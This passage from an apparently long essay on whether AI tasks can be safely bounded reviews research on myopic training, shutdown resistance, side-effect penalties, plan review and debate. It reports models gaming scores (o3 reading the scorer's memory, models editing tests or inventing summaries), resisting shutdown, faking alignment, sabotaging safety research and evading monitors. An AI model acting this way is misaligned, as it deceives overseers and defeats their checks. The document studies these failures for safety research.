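Developers might instead shorten the time horizon in training. A commenter on Soares's essay about wanting had suggested having a person rate each hour of an AI's work on a long project. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a version of this at Google DeepMind, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action a that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it can expect later:

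r(s, a) + E[future reward].

This encourages planning, including plans that nobody intended. A multi-step reward hack is a plan in which at least two steps are needed to obtain an undeserved reward, and neither would be enough alone. MONA removes the future term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The system can still carry out long projects, but its foresight comes from what the overseer expects to work. In the fibrosis programme, a chemist would rate each proposed test by how promising it looked, and the system would get no reward for the number of compounds it had found after eight months. A step that is useful only because of some later trick would get no extra reward unless the chemist thought it looked promising.

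Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple environments, giving both methods the same feedback. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. This held over ten training runs with each method.

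In another environment, the model decided loan applications. An applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, but the model was supposed to ignore it. Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality despite a monitor. The model trained with MONA didn't use it, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without that information.

The third environment was a small grid in which a simulated agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. It could cheat by interfering with a camera, which let it score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked. An agent trained to look one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box and stopped. With a longer horizon, it learned to cheat. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise,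 there was a range of horizons at which it worked well without cheating. The safe horizon therefore depends on the quality of the overseer's judgement and isn't always the shortest one.

The overseer's approval also has to depend on whether a step looks good beforehand, not on how things turned out. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided. The model learned to influence the copy, and the cheating returned. This requirement resembles Bengio's rule against rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

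MONA doesn't prevent a bad action that is rewarded immediately. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised the tests and printed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that the model has no incentive to control later states and rewards; it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each step. The language-model experiments had just two steps, so they were much shorter than an eight-month search for compounds. The method may also reduce performance, and its developers don't recommend it for present systems. But these experiments are more direct evidence for bounded motives than a deadline is, because the unwanted plans disappeared when researchers changed the training horizon.

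### An order to stop halfway

A bounded task gives a system no reason to continue after it has finished, but may give it a reason to resist being stopped earlier. In the invented scoring example, if the board has a 5% chance of cancelling the search for compounds and cancellation counts as failure, the honest plan's probability of success falls from 0.95 to about 0.90 and its score to about 0.84. If the system could prevent cancellation by spending ten more units, its score would rise back to 0.88. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an evaluation of whether AI systems accept shutdown, cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues which found that unfinished tasks make some leading models resist shutdown.

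Counting a cancelled task as a success, the obvious fix, would give the system a reason to provoke the board into cancelling. The system would score 1 if the board cancelled the task on the first day, before the system had spent anything, compared with 0.89 for doing the work. Some intermediate score for cancellation would leave the system with no preference between the two outcomes, but the designers would have to find that score for every stage of the task.

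The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that this difficulty is quite general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's result, which concerns agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent acts on its preferences between the likely results, so if it expects to achieve more by staying on, it will tend to keep people from pressing the button.

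Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Suppose the compound-finder could deliver two compounds and stop on day 10, or run until day 20 and deliver either three or four. It would prefer four compounds on day 20 to three, but would have no preference between either of those outcomes and stopping on day 10 with two.

Having no preference between the options is different from finding them equally good. If the system valued two compounds on day 10 exactly as much as three on day 20, it would have to value four on day 20 more, which would give it a reason to make sure it ran until day 20. Having no preference avoids this, because slightly improving one option doesn't make the system prefer it to the other. Thornley also wants the agent to be neutral, meaning it won't give anything up to change the chances of a long or short run.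 The agent would still work well for however long it ran.

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. An agent does best by varying the length at random and working effectively at each length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), they report that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to do both. This is encouraging because the proposal might have been untrainable, but these agents only collected coins on a grid and had no concept of shutdown. The proposal would help with the weakest part of Drexler's argument, which is that a deadline doesn't ensure a component will let itself be stopped halfway through an assignment.

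### Do short episodes make short-sighted systems?

All these training methods reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so a goal of opening chests and a goal of collecting keys led to nearly the same behaviour. When researchers put the agent where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Deadlines could create the same ambiguity. If every training episode ends when its time is up, a system whose goal is to finish by the deadline behaves exactly like one whose goal is just to finish, and they differ only when they have a chance to continue past the deadline.

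*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) develops this worry mathematically. It considers a trained agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it met in training. The training rewards then don't determine how the agent values the states ahead, so the reward-swapping argument applies again. For any set of values that favours shutdown, there is another that fits the training just as well and favours staying on. This depends on the new situation having nothing in common with training, which will rarely be true for a language model trained on almost everything people have written.

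Replying to such examples, Thorstad similarly argues that as training covers more situations, a goal should have less room to go wrong in new ones, and that the simple agent with the keys is a poor model of a system with broad knowledge. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer quickly, it refused for the right reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but not how it would act in the middle of a long task. The LessWrong forum essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from giving that knowledge weight when acting. Its author thinks recent incidents give some evidence of models that have this knowledge but don't give it weight.

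Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA removes a reason for training to teach long-range cheating, but doesn't guarantee that a system won't cheat. If developers have already given a model a character, it might pursue aims that the later training never rewarded. Short-sighted training can also produce far-sighted behaviour. Language models, for example, learn mostly by predicting the next word, yet they write paragraphs that build towards a conclusion.

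A ten-minute training episode also has effects after it ends, because what the system does in it helps determine how training adjusts the system, and so how it or its successors will act later. A system whose goals are limited to the current task would ignore these effects, but one with any goal beyond the task could try to influence them.

At least one current model occasionally reasons about how its actions would shape future models. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They noticed it while reading transcripts of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Sometimes the model reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and so make similar actions more likely later. In other cases it considered what kind of agent it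 wanted to be in future, and this affected what it did. Nobody had tried to get it to reason this way, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It worries them because a system with bad goals would need the same ability in order to fake good behaviour in training and keep those goals for later. They add that GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. The transcripts came from standard evaluations, so they show what the model does when it may believe it is in training, but not that it changed the course of its own training. Written reasoning about the future also doesn't prove that a model has a lasting aim, since language models can repeat ideas about AI that they have read.

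The likely cause of the behaviour may matter more to Drexler's argument than the behaviour itself. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is testing or grading it. OpenAI has reported metagaming in one of its own models, towards the end of reinforcement learning, so elaborate that researchers found it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Reinforcement learning for language models consists of tasks that end, so if the guess is right, a long series of bounded tasks taught a model to think about what would come after them, although no single task gave it a reason to. Researchers would have to follow the reasoning throughout training to find out, as Højmark and Newman recommend, because they can't tell from the finished model when the reasoning began or what training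 rewarded at the time.

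## Can a task and its limits be specified and enforced as people mean them?

A system with no aim beyond its assignment can still do damage if the assignment, as written, isn't what people wanted. Suppose a laboratory in the fibrosis programme gives an AI system $50,000 and until Friday to find a compound that passes a certain assay (a laboratory test). The protein that drives the scarring makes a sample glow, and a compound passes if it cuts the glow by 80%. The assignment looks complete because it has a measurable result, a budget and a deadline.

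According to Drexler, engineers normally bound an objective by its purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. A task also needs an end point. In this invented case, the system follows the order exactly and still goes wrong in four ways.

| Part of the task | What the order states | How the system meets it and misses the intent | A better instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
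| Result | Cut the glow by 80% | It picks a dark dye that absorbs the light and never touches the protein | Confirm the result with a test that doesn't use light |
| Resources | Spend at most $50,000 | It uses up the next laboratory's frozen cells, which cost the project nothing | Count everything taken from shared stocks |
| Side effects | Nothing | It runs the only measuring machine day and night, which ruins another group's experiment | Keep to free slots in the booking calendar |
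| End | Deliver by Friday | It delivers on Friday, but its weekly order for fresh cells keeps billing the laboratory | Cancel or hand over everything the system started |

A competent chemist would avoid all four mistakes without being told, and people write short orders because they rely on that. A longer order helps, but its parts can conflict. Testing 400 compounds at $100 each costs $40,000. If 40 pass, a second test at $300 each adds $12,000, which brings the total to $52,000, or $2,000 over budget. The laboratory might prefer to test fewer compounds, spend the extra $2,000 or wait for next month's budget. Unless the order specifies how to weigh the result against the money, the system has to ask or guess.

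### The reply from translation

Drexler thinks people can mostly avoid writing out tasks and their limits. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, without giving it a formal definition of translation or a list of things it mustn't do. In his account, the examples, the measure of error and the limits on computing define the task implicitly. They also define it for software that designs translation systems, because that software has to produce a system that does well on the same task. This is why he thinks medical research can do without a formal definition of health.

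Where a task could do harm, he would add a model of human approval. News, novels, court records and advice columns describe what people did and what others thought of it, so a system could learn from them to predict which actions people would object to. Volunteers would try to find difficult cases that the model got wrong, and those cases would become new training data. If the model predicted that people would be concerned but not whether they would approve, the system would ask someone. Such a model would probably predict that people would object to emptying a neighbour's freezer, even though the laboratory's order didn't mention freezers.

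The comparison with translation is weaker for tasks that act on the world. A translation system only produces text, and a bilingual reader can check a sentence immediately. The compound-finder spends money, uses up materials and controls machines. Nobody has tens of millions of examples of well-run compound searches, and a mistake might go unnoticed until an animal falls ill a year later. The search adds to the difficulty because a system that screens 400 compounds hands over the few with the most extreme scores, and these are likely to include one whose score comes from a flaw in the assay.

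Drexler acknowledges that an approval model, which judges predicted consequences, may miss the ones nobody foresaw. He also thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, and he leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. That is a large concession in an argument about transformative AI, but it matters much less for a week's search for compounds, because most of what could go wrong would stay inside one building.

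### Putting a price on side effects

Another way to avoid listing every forbidden side effect is to penalise large effects in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. They reasoned that an accident such as breaking a machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including ones that the designers forgot to mention. The agent therefore has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

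Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent doesn't actually pursue these goals. It maximises its reward for the main task, R, minus a scaled version of the penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

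where λ sets how much side effects matter.

Suppose the compound-finder has three auxiliary goals, such as growing a healthy cell culture, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing now (the scores are invented). Using the last of a shared solvent would cut one score to 4 and another to 8. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, or 0.27 of the total of 30. Multiplying 0.27 by λ, which is 0.67 in the experiments' standard setting, gives a deduction of 0.18 for the action.

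The method also penalises gains in ability. If borrowing the hospital's computers would raise all three scores to 15, the penalty is 15, which takes about 0.34 off the system's score. Using those computers improved that score by at most 0.04 in the earlier example, so the penalty would deter the system from borrowing them, even though the computing never appeared in the accounts. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty for losses alone would ignore that.

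They tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it stayed stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The full version of the method, which used random auxiliary goals, produced the best outcome in all five. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random auxiliary goal in larger simulated worlds. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, though not all.

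The protection depends on what the agent compares its action with. If it compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to stop changes that people are making. If it instead uses what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own work. One agent earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it broke. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed both problems.

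However, comparing action with inaction only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with one point per step and a discount of 0.996 for each step of delay. Staying on forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it now is worth the full 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch in time. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1 point, even though the agent would be shut down if it never disabled the switch. Comparing several steps of action with several steps of inaction solved this problem, but those agents had a perfect model of their world.

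Designers also have to choose λ. In these worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, and the side effects returned when λ was very low. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, describes a more serious failure in *Appendix*, part of a series of essays on these penalties. A robot has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would let it teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful, and the penalty discourages it from moving closer to them. On its own, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove. But if it can build a helper, it does better by having the helper enter an alcove, teleport and press the button. Building the helper doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach an alcove, and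 the first robot then stands still, so it is never penalized.

The formula measures one agent's abilities, but here another agent has gained the power. This is a particular problem for an open agency, where a penalty on the orchestrator alone would miss what its contractors could do. The penalty would have to cover the whole organisation.

### How often models game bounded tasks

Most tests of AI agents are bounded tasks with an automatic score, so they show how often capable systems engage in reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

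METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) was one of the first detailed accounts of models gaming their scores. METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found that it gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On one of these tasks, o3 gamed the score in every run. When it had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer and returned that.

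o3 didn't do this because it misunderstood the task. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics program respected the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It gamed 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, although METR notes that this was probably still recognisable as a test. METR's human testers could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in a similar way. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 gamed all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a "more situational" instruction reduced the number to three.

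In the graphics task, o3 could already predict that the user would disapprove, but this prediction didn't control its actions. In an open agency, a separate critic could make the same prediction and reject the plan. Given these results, Drexler's approval model would need the authority to stop the work and the ability to recognise gaming.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made gaming easier to identify by setting tasks that models could not pass honestly. They took programming tasks with a written description and automatic tests, and changed a test to contradict the description. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. They told models to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

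On tasks from large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test required a wrong answer, and 54% of the time when the wrong test was included alongside the correct one. On short, self-contained problems where one test required a wrong answer, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others redefined "equal" so that any answer would count as correct.

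Better task design reduced the cheating a great deal for some models:

| Change in the assignment | Kind of task | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, including to stop at a faulty test | Short problems | From 92% to 1% | From over 85% to 33% |
| A command that ends the task and calls a person | Large software projects | From 54% to 9% | From 49% to 12% |

The command that calls a person matters especially for bounded tasks, because a system given an impossible task has to fail or cheat if the task can end only in success. The fibrosis programme sets conditions for stopping each task early, such as liver damage in the animals, and these now look like an important part of the specification. The command reduced honest performance only slightly, but it had much less effect on cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. Stricter wording also helped less on the large projects,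 where looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

Models also game tasks outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, including some from office work. In one, a model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the automatic check covers only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this and invented a summary of the missing article. All the leading models tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

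Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. This is a problem for the translation reply, which relies on training to supply the intended task, because this training also seems to have taught models to look for ways the score differs from what was intended.

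That lesson may spread to other behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned about ways to cheat and then trained on some of the company's real programming tasks. It learned to cheat on them, and afterwards it sabotaged safety research in 12% of trials and falsely appeared to share its developers' aims in half of its responses. Instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable in that setting largely prevented these wider effects, though the model cheated as much as before. What people tell a system about a flawed task can therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, even when it doesn't change how the system performs that task.

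METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR considers neither figure reliable. A customer who paid for every task that passed its tests, without checking how it passed, would be relying on something like the higher figure. In an earlier report, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR wrote that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

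*Reward Hacking*, a short summary of evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a clear case of a model using a resource that its score didn't count. The model had to make a training program run faster. It moved the computation into a function outside the part that the evaluators timed, so the measured time fell even though the program was no more efficient.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden code in a simulated system while obeying rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules in some runs. The rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter too. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described fewer than half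 of their attempts as wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so o3's clear answers about the graphics program don't show that models always recognise a breach.

### When ordinary instructions are enough

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives better evidence of how often ordinary instructions succeed than tests designed to expose cheating, which provide little. It measures how often an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026.

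This supports Drexler's claim that people can assign useful work without a formal specification. But an agent may understand a project and lack the skill to complete it, so the remaining 58.7% doesn't measure bad specifications. The rise from 2.5% could come from better skills, better understanding or both. Scores on the index are also based on the finished work, so an agent that ignored a spending limit but delivered a good design could still pass.

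### Enforcing limits from outside

A bank can enforce the $50,000 limit no matter how the system interprets the order. Outside mechanisms are less effective at controlling the result and the side effects, because they can enforce only what someone has found a way to measure.

One option is to restrict the system's access to part of the measurement. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance fell too, since a programmer learns from tests. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped them from passing by editing the tests, although other ways of cheating remained. The laboratory could similarly keep its second assay secret and run it on whatever compound the system delivers. This would prevent the system from selecting a compound to exploit that assay, but also from using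 the results to find a better one.

Another option is to stop the system when it goes wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. AI agents have sometimes acted outside their test environments, so developers have good reason to test both the barriers and the means of stopping a job.

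Thirty-five seconds is very little time in a chemistry laboratory and a lot of time for software. What an agent can do before it stops depends on the whole delay:

actions taken = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to halt).

If an agent places one unwanted order a second, nobody notices for ten minutes, and halting it takes another 35 seconds, it will place 635 orders. Noticing a minute earlier would prevent 60 of them, more than the 35 that an instant halt would prevent. Noticing is also less reliable than halting. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large software projects.

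The weekly order for cells would also keep running after the model's output was stopped, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about abort buttons. The laboratory could have a simple program hold every order for an hour before sending it to the supplier, and the delay would hardly matter if delivery takes two days. A system that defends a computer network couldn't wait an hour before each action, so its limits would have to work much faster.

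## Can people judge plans made by a more capable planner?

A spending cap keeps the fibrosis programme within its budget, but the board still has to judge whether its chosen plan is good. External planning protects people only if they can recognise bad plans, and these plans come from systems that know far more biology than anyone on the board.

Drexler thinks people can judge plans made by a more capable planner. In his design, the planner must express its plan in a form other systems can interpret, people can reject a badly explained plan, and rival critics look for flaws. If developers optimise the planner only for a plan's expected value given that the client accepts it, the planner also has no incentive to win clients over by distorting its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

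But somebody has to measure V. Developers could wait for results, but a drug plan takes years to produce any, and a plan that nobody accepts never produces any. If they ask experts to rate the plans instead, training rewards the planner for good ratings, so it again rewards persuasion. Simulations and quick laboratory tests avoid this problem where they are accurate, and Drexler's sketch of an AI design service depends on them. One part of the service discusses with people what they want, another turns that into technical specifications, and the core generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. He also notes that an adviser with no interest in manipulating anyone can still propose something that fits the request but defeats its purpose. Avoiding that depends on how well the system assesses its own options.

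### Good plans for unknown reasons

A commenter on *the open agency model* objected that a written plan isn't enough, and that people should also examine the network's internal activity while it produced the plan, for evidence that the plan isn't deceptive. A readable plan sets out what to do, but not why the planner preferred it to the alternatives.

Suppose two compounds look equally promising, and the planner recommends the one whose development needs three times as much computing. Every statement in the plan may be true, and the board may be right to approve it. If the planner always breaks such ties in favour of more computing, nobody could tell from one plan, though someone who compared two hundred might. Review still limits the damage, because the planner can only choose among plans that reviewers would approve. How much a planner's hidden reasons matter therefore depends on how reliably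 reviewers reject bad plans.

Whether people can judge a plan also depends on what they read. Another commenter pointed out that a plan for repairing ageing bodies with tiny machines might contain terabytes of instructions, which only other AI systems could check. Those systems could interpret every line, as Drexler requires, while people read a summary that an AI had written.

### The best-looking of 1,000 plans

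Even honest reviewers with no bias will overrate the plan they choose, because they choose it partly for its errors. Suppose the board's planning systems produce 1,000 plans (all the numbers here are invented). Each plan has a real quality Q, and the reviewers judge it with an error E, so what they see is

Score = Q + E.

Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of that score, about 2.3, is the plan's real quality and the other half is the reviewers' error.

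The board is far too optimistic about its favourite, but it has still chosen well. A plan picked at random would average 0, and a perfect judge would have found one at about 3.2. Having more plans to choose from also helps, and with a million the winner's real quality would be about 3.4.

These results depend heavily on what the errors are like:

| Reviewers' errors | Winner's score | Winner's real quality |
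|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| As in the second row, but with a standard deviation of 10 for one plan in 100 | About 15 | About 0.2 |
| As in the second row, but larger for worse plans (correlation −0.8) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

As a planner works further beyond its reviewers' understanding, we might expect the pattern in the third row, where the scores look better but the plans are worse.

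In the fourth row the errors have heavier tails, meaning reviewers occasionally misread a plan completely. They misread about ten of the 1,000 plans this way, and one of those nearly always wins. The board would do better to look at only ten plans, because probably none would be misread, and the winner's real quality would average about 1.0. With errors like these, a planner that produces more plans makes the outcome worse.

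In the last row, the planner influences the errors by making its weakest plans look best. The winner's score no longer looks suspiciously high, so the problem is harder to notice. At a correlation of −1, all the plans would look equally good.

A planner doesn't have to intend any of this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

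Bowkis and colleagues at AISI add that people can reach a bad conclusion from sound pieces of evidence. Suppose three studies support the fibrosis compound and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same strain of mouse, and that strain is the likely source of any error, the chance is close to one in ten. A reviewer could check each study carefully and still not notice that they share this weakness.

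### Proofs that a computer can check

The advantage of checking over producing is clearest in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, people can rely on it without following it, because a program such as Lean can check each step against fixed rules of logic.

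For a proof like this, the judging error in the example is practically zero. Lean would reject a wrong step no matter how confident the AI was, how well it wrote, or how many experts found the step convincing. The planner can be far more capable than the checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

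The fibrosis board has no theorem to check, and a proof about the drug would be only as good as its model of the body, as with Dalrymple's design. But a computer can check parts of the plan much as it would check a proof, including the budget, the dose calculations, the number of volunteers the trial needs and the software that runs the laboratory robots. If the board requires planners to put as much of the plan as possible into a form a computer can check, its members can spend their time on the rest, such as whether scarred mouse lungs are a good guide to human ones.

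### Weaker judges with AI critics

The board needs critics for those questions. Researchers have mostly studied them through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

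*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version closer to Drexler's. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. In three of the five combinations of models tested on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the proposer defend its answer. The critic helped even when the judge was much weaker than the proposer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points.

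Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers, because the critic gave them something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests the fibrosis board should ask its critics for claims it can test, such as a list of drugs that passed the same mouse test and then failed in people, and give little weight to a critic's overall opinion.

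A judge also has to stay reliable when a stronger system trains against it for a long time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the stronger model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that earned reward for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

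The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in accuracy is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose results don't get worse if they continue. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so it helped train a model that was more accurate than the judge. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, though a round of rebuttal made up for this.

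The result required a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. A cap of up to 150 words fixed this but sometimes kept the critic from fully explaining its objections. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Adding a critic therefore adds a second system that can win by misleading the judge.

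Debate has helped people too, though their accuracy started low. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. About half began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

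This supports Drexler's preference for rival advisers over one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser has an incentive to point out that evidence. But guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for approving a dangerous plan. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

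### How much a second opinion adds

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. In the selection example, a single reviewer whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 picks a plan with a real quality of 2.3. If the board averages the scores of four such reviewers, the chosen plan's real quality rises to about 2.9 when their errors are independent, but only to 2.4 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another.

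Real AI judges can be closer to the second case. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the leading judges shared most of their mistakes. Groups of models that discussed the answer did slightly worse than their strongest member alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with groups of similar AI judges, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed when the groups were diverse.

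The critics Drexler proposes have an advantage over these panels because they don't simply vote. Drexler argues that any one of them might expose a misleading answer, provided they don't collude. If one critic finds two references to a withdrawn study, that settles the matter even if nine others missed them. This works for flaws that people can confirm once someone points them out. Otherwise, the objection is just one more opinion, and people have to decide whom to believe.

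### When the planner is also persuasive

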